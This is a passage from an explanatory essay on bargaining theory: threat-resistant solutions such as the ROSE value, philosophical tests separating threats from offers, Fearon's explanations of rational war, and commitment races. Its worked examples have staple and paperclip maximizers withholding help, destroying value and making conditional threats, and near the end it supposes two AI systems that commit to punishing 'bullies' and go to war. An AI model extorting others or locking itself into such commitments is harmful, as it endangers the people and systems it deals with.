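Stuart Armstrong suggested a different version in a comment on the 2013 post, in which each side gets the amount that the other side considers fair for it. If the proposer thinks it deserves $60 and the responder thinks $50 each is fair, the proposer gets $50, the responder gets $40, and $10 goes to nobody. This wastes less than a one-in-six chance of no deal would. Another reader objected that the proposer would get $50 whatever it left for the responder, so it would have no reason to leave anything. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this because any move away from a fair split lowers the proposer's expected payoff, if only slightly.

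Yudkowsky's rule fails Selten's test, because once the proposer has offered $40, the responder can only lose by refusing. The rule deters unfair demands only if the proposer knows about it beforehand and believes the responder will follow it. Yudkowsky's programs can check this by reading each other's code. Bharat would need a reputation or some way to bind himself, just as Anju did to make her threat credible.

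The rule also assumes that the responder already knows what is fair. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and asks readers to imagine some "magical" solution that supplies the fair division. If Bharat took his idea of fairness from Nash's 1953 theory, he would think $240 was Anju's fair share and pay it every time. To resist threats, he needs a standard of fairness that threats can't change.

### The ROSE value

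*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* makes a first attempt at such a standard. Diffractor suggests that the fallback should be something both sides would really do if talks failed, and that they should split the surplus equally. More precisely, the fallback should be a correlated equilibrium, a plan that neither side would want to depart from alone and that may use a shared random signal. The mineral-water sellers, for example, would fall back on normal competition instead of flooding the market.

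This has the same problem that Selten's test had with nesting. Games often have many such equilibria, and a tiny change in one side's preferences can switch the fallback from one to another. Diffractor wanted a rule under which small changes in preferences have only small effects.

The result, from 2022, is the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. The rule gives each side the average of what it would get by acting first and what it would get by acting second.

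1. The first mover chooses an action. It expects the other side to respond in whatever way is best for itself.
2. The first mover pays the other side just enough to choose the response with the largest joint payoff instead. The first mover keeps the rest.
3. The second mover then proposes the plan with the largest joint payoff of all. It guarantees the first mover the amount from step 2 and keeps whatever is left.

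The first mover therefore gets the largest value, over all its possible actions, of

best joint payoff − other side's best own payoff,

where both amounts assume that the first mover has taken the action in question. The second mover gets the largest joint payoff in the whole game minus this amount.

Diffractor does not apply the rule to the hot-dog vendors, but their case is a good test of it. If vendor 1 moves first and goes to the beach, vendor 2 would go there too and earn $100. At the airport vendor 2 would earn only $80, but the two would earn more together, $180. Vendor 1 therefore pays vendor 2 $20 to go to the airport and keeps $80. If vendor 1 went to the airport itself, it would be left with only $40 ($240 − $200), so it chooses the beach. Vendor 2 then proposes the best plan, which is worth $240, gives vendor 1 its $80 and keeps $160.

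If vendor 2 moves first, it also goes to the beach. Vendor 1 could make $50 there. If vendor 1 goes to the airport instead, the joint profit is $240, of which vendor 1 gets $50 and vendor 2 keeps $190. Averaged over the two orders, vendor 1 gets $65 and vendor 2 gets $175.

The coco value was $95 and $145. Under the ROSE value, Vendor 1 gets the $50 it would earn if both vendors looked after only themselves, plus just $15 of the $90 that cooperation adds. The two rules disagree even though neither vendor has an unpleasant threat to make, so the ROSE value does more than remove such threats from the coco value.

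### Why a power to destroy earns nothing

If vendor 1 had a button that destroyed $60 of vendor 2's profit at no cost to vendor 1, the coco value would give vendor 1 an extra $30. Under the ROSE value, the button would change neither vendor's share. If vendor 1 moves first, pressing the button lowers the best joint profit from $180 to $120 and vendor 2's best own profit from $100 to $40, so the difference is still $80. If vendor 2 moves first, the most that vendor 1 can earn for itself is still $50.

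The same subtraction works for any harm that one side can inflict no matter what the other side does. Diffractor proved that buttons that cause such harm don't change the two sides' values, however much damage they can do and even if only one side has one.

The calculation for staples and paperclips is again not Diffractor's own. Suppose the nesting ratio is 0.5, so one paperclip counts as two staples. Suppose also that the staple side already owns 1/3 of the matter and the paperclip side 2/3, in line with their odds of winning a fight. The staple side can choose whether to nest paperclips, and the paperclip side can only give matter in exchange.

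If the staple side moves first, it gets 1/3 whether it nests, withholds nesting, or also destroys paperclips. If it nests, the joint payoff is 2 and the paperclip side's own payoff is 5/3, which leaves 1/3. If it withholds nesting, both amounts fall by 1/3, which leaves 5/3 − 4/3 = 1/3. If it also destroys 1/4 of a unit of paperclips, both fall by another 1/2, which leaves 7/6 − 5/6 = 1/3. If the paperclip side moves first, it gets 2 minus the 1/3 that the staple side could secure for itself. In both orders, the result is 1/3 of a unit of staples and 5/6 of a unit of paperclips.

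Both powers get the staple side extra matter under the coco value, but neither does under the ROSE value. The division also no longer depends on what the staple side would do about nesting if the talks failed, a question Selten's test left open.

If nesting leaves the staple side with fewer staples, the ROSE value makes up for the loss and no more. For example, if nesting uses up a tenth of the staples, the staple side receives just enough extra matter to keep its 1/3 of a unit of staples, and the paperclip side gets about 0.81 of a unit of paperclips. Nash's solution, with a fight as the fallback, gave the staple side about 0.47 and the paperclip side about 0.74. A seller may find the ROSE value harsh, since a baker whose bread is already in the oven could expect almost nothing for it.

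The ROSE value also leaves the power ratio in place. The staple side starts with a third of the matter because it would probably lose a fight. The rule would not satisfy Rawls, who wanted to remove every advantage of that kind.

### The axiom that has to go

Under the ROSE value, gaining a new action can lower a player's value, which violates the axiom Diffractor had objected to. The game of Chicken shows what this changes. Suppose that if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100.

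If only one car has a steering wheel, the ROSE value is 5 for the driver who can't turn and −1 for the one who can. If both cars have steering wheels, the drivers are in the same position and each gets 2, so the driver who couldn't turn loses 3 by gaining a steering wheel.

The coco value is 2 for each driver in both cases, so it satisfies the axiom, but only because it counts the second driver's threat to crash into a car that can't turn. Carrying out that threat would leave the second driver with −100 instead of −1, and the driver with no steering wheel could do nothing in response. Any rule that satisfies the axiom has to let this threat affect the split.

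The ROSE value gives people less reason to build weapons, but it breaks the axiom and so creates the incentive to disable oneself that Kalai and Kalai warned about. In their example of two neighbours with sprinklers, it gives each neighbour 3 when both sprinklers work, but gives 5 to a neighbour whose sprinkler breaks. The axiom still holds for whichever side moves first, since that side can ignore an option it doesn't want.

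### How firm the solution is

Diffractor has a proof that no other rule will do, but only for a special case in which one side, Bob, can act and the other, Alice, can only pay him. Let b be the most that Bob could get by pleasing himself, and let t be the largest joint payoff. The ROSE value gives Bob b and Alice t − b. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose Bob's only options are a button that gives exactly this result and those of his actions that give Alice at least t − b. Bob can secure b by pressing the button, and Alice can secure t − b by refusing to pay. Together these amounts use up the whole of t, so nothing else is possible.
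2. Give Bob the power to destroy any amount of either side's payoff. If threats earn nothing, the result stays the same.
3. Add Bob's remaining actions. Each gives Alice less than t − b and gives Bob no more than b, so he could already have produced the same result by pressing the button and destroying something. Redundant options change nothing.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than b, but he can still secure b by pleasing himself. Since the solution is efficient, Alice gets the remaining t − b.

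The last step uses the axiom that the ROSE value does not satisfy in general. Diffractor accepts it here because Alice can respond to Bob's options only by paying him. To extend the proof to games where both sides can act, Diffractor needed axioms that seemed less natural, so it remains open whether the ROSE value is the only reasonable rule of this kind.

Further problems arise when the two sides can't pay each other. Diffractor then takes the slope of the frontier at a possible outcome as the exchange rate between the two utilities, and calculates the ROSE value at that rate. If the calculation gives the same outcome, that outcome is a solution. Some bargaining problems have several solutions, including one of Diffractor's examples, which has three. Diffractor has not proved that every game has at least one.

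Every solution to a bargaining problem leaves both sides better off than if a coin toss decided who gets their way. Diffractor suggests that the two sides could hold another round of bargaining to choose among the solutions, and further rounds if necessary, with less at stake each time. When a reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from making new threats in those rounds, Diffractor answered that each successful round would raise the minimum each side could expect, so both would lose little if a later round broke down.

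In these solutions, unlike Nash's, the fallback matters only because it limits how much each side can demand. In Tomasik's example of animal welfarists and deep ecologists, if a failed deal would leave both sides with 0, Nash's solution would give the welfarists about 58 and the ecologists about 67. If the welfarists could threaten to push the ecologists down to −100, Nash's solution would change to about 82 and 33. The ROSE solution gives the welfarists about 67 and the ecologists about 56 with or without the threat. The welfarists could already demand everything when the ecologists' fallback was 0, so lowering it doesn't let them demand more.

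### Conditional threats

The protection against destructive buttons covers only harm that doesn't depend on what the victim does. Diffractor concedes that a side can still gain from an action that hurts the other side unless the other side gives way. For example, the staple side might build a machine that destroys 1/4 of a unit of paperclips unless the paperclip side hands over all its matter. If the paperclip side does so, the staple side nests as many paperclips as it can.

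If the staple side moves first and builds the machine, the paperclip side can refuse and keep 5/12 of a unit of paperclips, or hand over its matter and get the 1/2 unit that fits inside the staples. It gets more by handing over its matter, so it does, and the staple side gets a full unit of staples. If the paperclip side moves first, the staple side gets 1/3, as before, and the paperclip side gets 5/6. Averaged over the two orders, each side gets 2/3.

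The staple side could also make only the nesting conditional, by arranging to nest paperclips if it first receives another third of the matter. It then gets 2/3 if it moves first and 1/3 if it moves second, for an average of 1/2.

| What the staple side can do | Coco value: staples and paperclips | ROSE value: staples and paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Nest or withhold | 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/3 and 5/6 |
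| Nest, withhold or destroy 1/4 unit | 3/4 and 5/8 | 1/3 and 5/6 |
| Make nesting depend on receiving matter | 1/2 and 3/4 | 1/2 and 3/4 |
| Make nesting and destruction depend on it | 3/4 and 5/8 | 2/3 and 2/3 |

This is a serious gap, since most real threats are conditional. A kidnapper, for example, threatens to harm the hostage only if the family refuses to pay. But the ROSE value limits the gains from threats more than the coco value does. With a more destructive machine, the staple side's coco value would rise until it had all the matter. Its ROSE value would stay at 2/3, because it can't get more than everything when it moves first and gets only 1/3 when it moves second. The ROSE value rewards threats according to what the threatener could gain from them rather than, in Diffractor's words, "in proportion to how bad you make the threat".

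Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, although much about it remained to be worked out. One reader of the original proposal pointed out that such a rule is hard to design because an agent that says it will act differently depending on what it receives may be making a threat or offering a trade.

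## Is withholding a benefit a threat?

Most people would call it a threat if the staple side said it would destroy paperclips. Refusing to nest them is less clearly a threat. Calling it one implies that the paperclip side stands to lose something, and whether it does depends on the baseline outcome from which we measure its gains and losses.

### Two baselines for one refusal

Suppose again that the nesting ratio is 0.5 and that the staple side loses nothing by nesting. The staple side says it will not nest any paperclips unless half of the matter goes to staples. The paperclip side gets 3/4 of a unit if it agrees and can expect 2/3 of a unit from a fight if it refuses.

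If the staple side would have left its staples empty anyway, the paperclip side could expect only 2/3 of a unit of paperclips before it heard the proposal, so the proposal can only help it. But if the staple side would have nested paperclips anyway, the paperclip side could expect 5/6, and the proposal leaves it worse off whether it agrees or refuses. The Nash solution also depends on which baseline applies. With empty staples, it gives the earlier result of 1/2 a unit of staples and 3/4 of a unit of paperclips. With nested paperclips, the fallback of 1/3 and 5/6 is already on the frontier, so there is no surplus to divide and the staple side has no leverage.

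*Coercive Offers* (Stevens, 1988) describes Hillel Steiner's classification, which uses the same comparison. In it, a is the value to the recipient of agreeing, b is the value of refusing, and n is the value of what would have happened with no proposal. A proposal is an offer if a > b = n and a threat if n > a > b. If a > n > b, it is a mixture of the two, which philosophers call a throffer. Stevens objects that an offer can also be unattractive, with b greater than a, but that doesn't matter here because a is 3/4 and b is 2/3. The demand is therefore an offer if n is 2/3 and a threat if n is 5/6. If there was a one-in-four chance that the staple side would have nested anyway, n is 17/24 and the demand is a throffer. It becomes a threat once that chance exceeds one half.

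Destruction is easier to classify than withholding. Suppose the staple side demands 3/4 of the matter and says it will otherwise withhold nesting and destroy 1/4 of a unit of paperclips. The paperclip side gets 5/8 if it agrees and 5/12 if it refuses. Both amounts are below 2/3, so the demand is a threat on either baseline.

### Extortion and trade

The payoffs from agreeing and refusing can't show which baseline is right. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000.

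The same numbers could describe a business partnership. Suppose Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, but by working together they can end up with a total of $20,000, of which Alice takes $11,000. With $9,500 and zero as the fallbacks, Nash's solution would give Alice $14,750 and Bob $5,250 in both stories. Baumann therefore treats extortion and bargaining over gains from trade as having the same payoff structure. But in the extortion story, Alice could also leave the button alone, and both would keep their $10,000.

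Baumann also finds that extortion and trade differ in what happens before and after the bargain. Paying an extortionist encourages more extortion, while a successful trade encourages more trade. People who expect extortion prepare for it, for example by accumulating knowledge instead of money, since an extortionist can't use their knowledge. People who expect to trade try to make trading easier.

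Decision theory gives inaction no special standing, so it doesn't support defining the baseline as what happens if the other side does nothing. A decision problem lists the available actions and how much the agent values their outcomes, without marking any action as "doing nothing". Suppose the staple side's factory puts paperclips inside every staple unless someone switches that step off. Withholding the paperclips would then require an action and nesting them would not, but the payoffs would be the same as before. If the paperclips would rust without oil that only the staple side could supply, that side could destroy them by doing nothing.

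Baumann mentions a different default, which is what an agent would do if it simply maximized its own utility. Under it, Alice would keep her $500, so threatening to press the button is extortion. But for a staple side that can nest at no cost, this default is undefined, as it was under Selten's test.

The definition also technically counts it as extortion to threaten a pure egoist with punishment for failing to help in an emergency, because the egoist would not help by default. Yet the average person benefits from laws that make this threat and regards them as legitimate. Baumann suggests that the relevant test may be whether a practice helps or harms the average agent compared with a world without it. By this standard, charging for nesting is easier to defend than charging for not destroying paperclips, because the first encourages people to design useful staples and the second encourages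 them to build weapons.

### Nozick on threats and offers

*Coercion*, a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, gives the most influential account of the baseline. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his conditions, A coerces B when A credibly says that a certain action by B will have a consequence that makes the action less attractive, and B refrains from the action partly to avoid that consequence.

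These conditions alone don't separate threats from offers. A salesman who provides holidays only to people who pay also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. Nozick therefore compared the consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber makes a threat because his victim would normally keep both her money and her health, while the salesman makes an offer because his customer would not normally get a free holiday.

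But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner who beats his slave regularly proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to what the slave could predict, because he would otherwise have been beaten as usual, but a threat relative to what morality requires, because nobody should beat him at all. When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

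The rule can also favour the predicted baseline. An addict's supplier usually sells him a dose for $20 but now demands that he also beat someone up. Morality doesn't require anyone to sell the drug, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counted the new demand as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes this as a shift of framework between the two cases. Teaching notes titled *Coercion* (2026) raise a different doubt. If a shop that has sold bread at the same price for a year starts charging much more, the new price may be unfair, but it doesn't seem to be a threat.

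Under Nozick's rule, whether the staple side is making a threat or an offer depends on whether it has a moral duty to help. Suppose everyone predicts that it will leave its staples empty, but morality requires agents to help others when they lose nothing by doing so. The paperclip side prefers the moral baseline, which gives it 5/6, so the rule uses that baseline and the refusal to nest is a threat. If there is no such duty, the predicted and moral baselines both give the paperclip side 2/3, and the staple side is making an offer.

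Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences to decide what counts as a threat, even when prediction and morality agree. The encyclopedia entry objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so by this test a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Likewise, any demand from the staple side would be a threat, because the paperclip side would prefer to have all the matter.

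The table applies several possible baselines to the two things the staple side can do. It assumes the staple side can destroy at most 1/4 of a unit of paperclips.

| Baseline | Paperclips the paperclip side could expect | Is refusing to nest a threat? | Is destroying paperclips a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary course, if staples are normally empty | 2/3 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary course, if staples normally contain paperclips | 5/6 | Yes | Yes |
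| Morality, if it requires costless help | 5/6 | Yes | Yes |
| No staple side, with all the matter unclaimed | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| No staple side, with each side's share of matter already fixed | 2/3 | No | Yes |
| Staple side's best response to failed talks, if nesting and destroying are both costly | 2/3 | No | Yes |
| Staple side's best response to failed talks, if both are free | 5/12 to 5/6 | Unclear | Unclear |

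The moral baseline could also change the division of matter. If morality required an equal split of matter regardless of military power, as well as free nesting, the baseline would be 1/2 a unit of staples and 3/4 of a unit of paperclips. The staple side gets exactly this outcome from Nash's solution by withholding. Someone who held this view would say that the staple side's leverage had gained it no more than it was owed.

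### Acts with no other purpose

One proposed test is whether a side would do the harmful thing only because the other side dislikes it. In Nozick's example, discussed in the notes on *Coercion*, an employer says the business will close if the workers elect a union. The statement is a threat if the employer would prefer to stay open, and a warning if the business would close anyway and the employer only wants to inform the workers. Nozick also counted it as a threat if the employer didn't care either way and announced the closure to deter the workers.

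A staple side that can nest without losing anything is like the indifferent employer. If it refuses to nest only to get concessions from the paperclip side, the refusal is a threat. If nesting used up a tenth of its staples, it would have its own reason not to nest, and the refusal would be a warning. Destroying paperclips is a threat unless the staple side has another reason to do it, such as melting them down to make staples.

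In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the law professor Elhauge (2016) replaces this question about motives with a factual test. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened in a world where nobody could make the threat. A contrived threat may still be credible, since making it can give the threatener a reputation to protect. Under this test, a staple side that never thinks about paperclips and leaves its staples empty is giving an uncontrived warning, even though it would lose nothing by nesting.

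Elhauge applies the test to a 2012 case about Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Supreme Court let Congress withhold new funds from states that refused to expand the programme, but not take away the funds they already received. Congress could legally have ended either kind of funding. Elhauge explains the difference by what Congress would have done if it could not attach the condition. It would have continued the existing programme but not paid the extra money. By the same reasoning, the staple side may ask for something in return for nesting that it would not otherwise start, but it may not threaten to stop nesting that it would otherwise continue.

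Elhauge rejects Nozick's moral baseline because banning a warning doesn't prevent the act it warns of. If the slave owner couldn't propose his bargain, he would beat the slave as usual, and the slave would lose a chance to avoid the beating. Elhauge would instead increase the penalty for the immoral conduct itself.

The test works best when there is a known price. In 1849, three whaling ships found another stranded in the Arctic and bought its whale oil for very little. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Taking the oil was already highly profitable at the price set by salvage law, so the crews would have taken it even if they could not have demanded a better deal.

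No such price exists for nesting. Elhauge admits that the test does not help when two parties bargain over a surplus that neither can get elsewhere. If the staple side couldn't hold out for more, it would nest paperclips in return for slightly over 1/3 of the matter. If the paperclip side couldn't hold out, it would let nearly 2/3 go to staples. When the staple side insists on half, its refusal to accept less is therefore contrived, but so is the paperclip side's refusal to give more. The test can determine whether the staple side may demand matter in return for nesting, but not how much.

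### Would the target prefer the other side never to have appeared?

People are usually glad to have met a trader but wish they had never met an extortionist. A second set of notes, *Coercion* (2026), attributes a similar baseline to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who compared a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened.

The paperclip side and the staple side compete for the same matter, so each would prefer that the other had never existed, even if neither ever made a demand. A narrower version of the test removes only the ability in question. Under Nash's 1953 theory, the staple side's ability to nest raises what the paperclip side gets from 2/3 to 3/4, and its ability to destroy 1/4 of a unit then lowers that to 5/8. The paperclip side would therefore want the staple side to keep the first ability and lose the second.

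This separates the two cases, but the answer depends on how we describe the ability. If staples had always contained paperclips, the staple side's new ability would be to leave them out. That would lower the paperclip side from 5/6 to 3/4, which it would regret.

Another philosopher, David Zimmerman, would count an offer as coercive if the proposer had actively kept the recipient from something better. In his example, an employer offers a tiny wage to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Similarly, the baseline would be 5/6 if the paperclip side could put its own paperclips into the staples but the staple side had locked the staples to keep it out.

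Frankfurt also allowed that refusing a benefit can be a threat. According to the notes on *Coercion*, a refusal counts as a threat only if the recipient can't easily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss, and faces an unfair price for it. Only the staple side can provide nesting, but the paperclip side probably doesn't need it, since that side can expect 2/3 of a unit without it. The unfair-price condition is a bigger problem for bargaining theory, because it is circular if the theory must identify threats before it can find a fair price.

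### Abilities acquired in order to bargain

A side might also take up a harmful habit so that others will pay it to stop. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes someone who thinks animals don't matter morally and starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to give it up. If he had always eaten meat, the payment would be an ordinary trade.

Whether an ability counts as a threat depends on both why a side acquired it and whether using it can make the pie larger. Purpose alone is not enough, because a baker also builds an oven to sell bread, and a staple side that invents nesting to charge for it has likewise made something useful. A weapon that the staple side builds only to be paid for not using it adds nothing to what the two sides can produce.

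The test is more useful when a side changes its own habits or preferences. Suppose the staple side mildly likes paperclips and would nest them anyway, but removes this preference before the talks begin. It can then truthfully say that it won't nest without something in return. This refusal is credible, and it is only a warning if judged by what the staple side would now do. But the staple side gave up its preference for the same reason that Ord's meat-eater took up his diet, so the paperclip side could reasonably insist on the earlier baseline of 5/6.

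The paperclip side may have no way to find out that this has happened. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. If Victoria gives money to the poor in return for Paul's becoming a vegetarian, she has to trust that he would not have become one anyway, and he may not know this himself. The problem is small when buying from a greengrocer, who rarely gives vegetables away. It is worse between friends, who already want to help each other. A staple side known to like paperclips would have the same trouble convincing anyone that its staples would otherwise be empty.

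### Which views need the distinction

None of these approaches depends on whether withholding a benefit counts as a threat. Nash's 1953 theory and the coco value treat withholding and destroying alike. On a strict power view, the matter is divided according to the odds of winning, whatever the staple side says. Selten's test depends only on what the staple side would do after a refusal. Nash's 1950 solution needs a baseline as an input, but it makes no difference whether anyone calls a departure from that baseline a threat.

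The distinction between withholding a benefit and making a threat matters most to people who think threats should earn nothing. Gauthier's proviso forbids worsening another's position, so it needs a baseline from which to measure. The ROSE value gives the staple side nothing extra for either plain withholding or plain destruction, so it doesn't have to classify either as a threat. But the problem of classification returns when the staple side makes its actions conditional.

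Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair demands depends on the baseline even more. Suppose the staple side makes a final demand for half of the matter. If it would otherwise have left its staples empty, and the paperclip side regards Nash's solution as fair, then half is a fair share and the paperclip side should accept. If the staple side would otherwise have nested paperclips, its fair share is 1/3. It can already expect 1/3 from a fight, so any chance of acceptance would raise its expected share above 1/3, and the paperclip side has to refuse every time.

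If the paperclip side is known to accept such demands, it gets 3/4 of a unit from either kind of staple side. If it is known to refuse them, it gets 5/6 from a staple side that would have nested anyway and 2/3 from one that would not. The paperclip side therefore loses 1/12 of a unit by either mistake, and refusing is the better policy only if the chance that the staple side would have nested anyway is more than one half.

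## What happens when both sides commit

The paperclip side's refusal to give anything in return for nesting works only if the staple side can still lower its demand. Suppose the staple side considers Nash's solution fair and has committed to accepting no less than half of the matter. The paperclip side thinks that a side should gain nothing by withholding help, as under the ROSE value, and has committed to accepting no less than 5/6 of a unit of paperclips.

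Suppose the staple side commits to getting half of the matter as staples, and the paperclip side commits to getting 5/6 of a unit of paperclips. Turning half of the matter into staples allows at most 3/4 of a unit of paperclips. The paperclip side can get 5/6 only if the staple side accepts 1/3 of the matter. No division meets both demands, so the two sides fight, and they can expect 1/3 of a unit of staples and 2/3 of a unit of paperclips. The staples stay empty after the fight, which wastes the 1/6 of a unit of paperclips they could have held. The paperclip side would have done better to accept 3/4, and the staple side would have lost nothing by accepting 1/3. If the staple side has also committed to destroying 1/4 of a unit of paperclips after a refusal, the paperclip side can expect only 5/12.

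### Why rational parties fight

Fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than some settlement would, so Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show what keeps them from settling. He finds two explanations convincing.

One explanation is private information that its owner has reason to misrepresent. In Fearon's $100 example, if each player is certain of winning, each expects $80 after paying the $20 cost of a fight, and no division can give both that much. But two rational players with the same information should agree on the odds, so each must know something that the other doesn't. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but each can get a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

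A fight can also break out when the two agree on the odds. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and A makes a final demand. A thinks there is a 60% chance that fighting would cost B $40 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only $10. If A demands $60, B will accept either way. If A demands $90, B will accept only if its cost is $40. A expects to get $30 from a fight, so the larger demand is worth 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $30 = $66 on average. That is more than $60, so A demands $90 despite the 40% risk of a fight.

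B can't remove this risk by announcing its costs. Whatever its costs are, B would make the announcement that led A to demand the least, so A learns nothing from it. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because Germany's leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

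To be believed, a state may have to do something a less determined state would not risk, such as mobilizing its troops, and this can itself make war more likely. Sometimes a state can't reveal the truth without losing an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, the plan would have been less likely to work.

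The paperclip side has the same reason to doubt the staple side when it says that it would otherwise leave its staples empty.

Fearon's other answer is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose that in the $100 example, a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning to 75%. Each player can then expect $55 from attacking first, so each would need at least $55 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, but smaller ones still narrow the range of settlements that will hold.

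A shift in power can have a similar effect. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide in each of four years, and a war in any year would cost each side $20 and decide who gets everything from then on. The odds are even in the first year, but from the second year A would win 90% of the time. If B fights at once, it can expect half of the $400, minus the $20 cost, or $180. If it waits, A will later offer it only what it could then expect from a war, which is 10% of $300 minus $20, or $10. Even if A lets B have the whole $100 in the first year, B gets only $110 in total, so it attacks. An equal split every year would give each of them $200, more than the $180 either can expect from fighting at once, but A can't bind itself to keep offering it. As Fearon points out, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

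Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. The parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

### Pretending to be stubborn

In the opening example, both sides were bound to their demands. A side that isn't bound may pretend to be, and the other side may not be able to tell. Abreu and Gul modeled this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), and Abreu and Pearce later extended the model to threats. In both versions, each player has a small chance of being stubborn, and a rational player can imitate a stubborn one while it waits for the other to give in. Once a player reveals that it is rational, it soon has to give in.

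Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a simple formula for how long the waiting lasts. Let a and b be the shares of the surplus that players 1 and 2 demand, where a + b is more than 1. Player 2 could have 1 − a now. If it discounts the future at rate r₂, waiting costs it r₂(1 − a) per unit of time. If player 1 gives in, player 2 gets b instead of 1 − a, a gain of a + b − 1. Player 2 is willing either to wait or to give in only if player 1 gives in at the rate

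λ₁ = r₂(1 − a) / (a + b − 1).

The same formula with the players reversed gives player 2's rate.

The formula applies to staples and paperclips, which neither paper discusses, if each side gets its fallback while it waits. Suppose the nesting ratio is 0.5, the staple side demands 7/12 of the matter, and the paperclip side offers it 5/12. Each side is then demanding three quarters of the surplus. If both discount the future at 5% a year, each gives in at a rate of 0.05 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 2.5% a year. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, a rational side can take up to 184 years to give in, and two stubborn sides never agree.

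Neither side can expect to gain by waiting. A rational staple side can expect at most the equivalent of 5/12 of a unit of staples now, and a rational paperclip side at most 17/24 of a unit of paperclips, which is what each would get by giving in immediately. Delay therefore uses up half the gain from nesting.

As with Anju and Bharat, demanding more makes a player weaker. Suppose the staple side demands half of the matter and the paperclip side demands almost all of the 5/6. The staple side would gain very little by giving in, so it loses very little by waiting, while the paperclip side loses much more. In equilibrium, a rational paperclip side gives in almost at once, and only a truly stubborn one holds out.

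Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears if stubborn players are very rare and the other players can choose among many stubborn demands to imitate. Each player's share is then inversely proportional to its discount rate, as in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. The result doesn't depend on who makes offers when, as long as both can make them often.

The same kind of bluffing may explain why so many deals come just before a deadline. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) presents a model in which rational players imitate stubborn ones and hold out while they are unsure exactly when the deadline will arrive.

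Access to a court, or the option of going to war, can make a bluffer's position worse. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) studies a player who sometimes gets the chance to issue an ultimatum. The other player must then either accept the demand or let an outside process decide. A player with a strong case issues an ultimatum whenever the chance arises, so a player who stays silent starts to look weak. When strong cases are very rare, these chances never help the player who gets them. If both players discount the future at 5% a year and the chances arrive at a rate of 15% a year, they cut that player's share from a half to a quarter.

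### Commitment races

If rivals could bind themselves reliably, they could keep deals that one side would later want to break. But they could also bind themselves to demands. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this would tempt each side to commit as early as possible, before thinking carefully about what to commit to.

The staple and paperclip sides illustrate the temptation, although the numbers are not Kokotajlo's. Each side can stay flexible or bind itself to the demand in the previous example. If both stay flexible, they settle on Nash's solution. If only one is bound, the other gives in. Each cell gives the staple side's result first.

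| | Paperclip side stays flexible | Paperclip side binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Staple side stays flexible | 1/2 and 3/4 | 5/12 and 19/24 |
| Staple side binds itself | 7/12 and 17/24 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

When both sides can commit, they are playing a game of Chicken. For either side, the possible gain from binding itself is as large as the possible loss, so it should bind itself if it thinks the other is more likely than not to stay flexible. If neither can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each binds itself half the time, so both do in a quarter of their negotiations, and those end in a fight.

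A side that learns the other is already bound by a commitment does best to give in. Each side therefore wants the other to learn of its commitment, and would rather not learn of the other's before making its own. Kokotajlo argues that whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knew when it committed, not on clock time. An agent that studies its rivals for longer may discover commitments that it then has to adapt to.

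The argument applies to consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether earlier bad behaviour created the choice they face. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more.

Hasty commitments can clash even when both sides mean only to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's solution would give. The other judges bullying by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Like Gauthier's rule for the two musicians, that solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When the two systems meet years later, they end up at war.

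In the staples example, both rules give each side half of the matter, but the rules differ when the frontier is curved. If Tomasik's animal welfarists and deep ecologists would both get 0 without a deal, Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 58 and the ecologists about 67, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 62. If the welfarists insist on 62 and the ecologists on 67, both get 0, although they could have reached a deal if either side had conceded 5 points.

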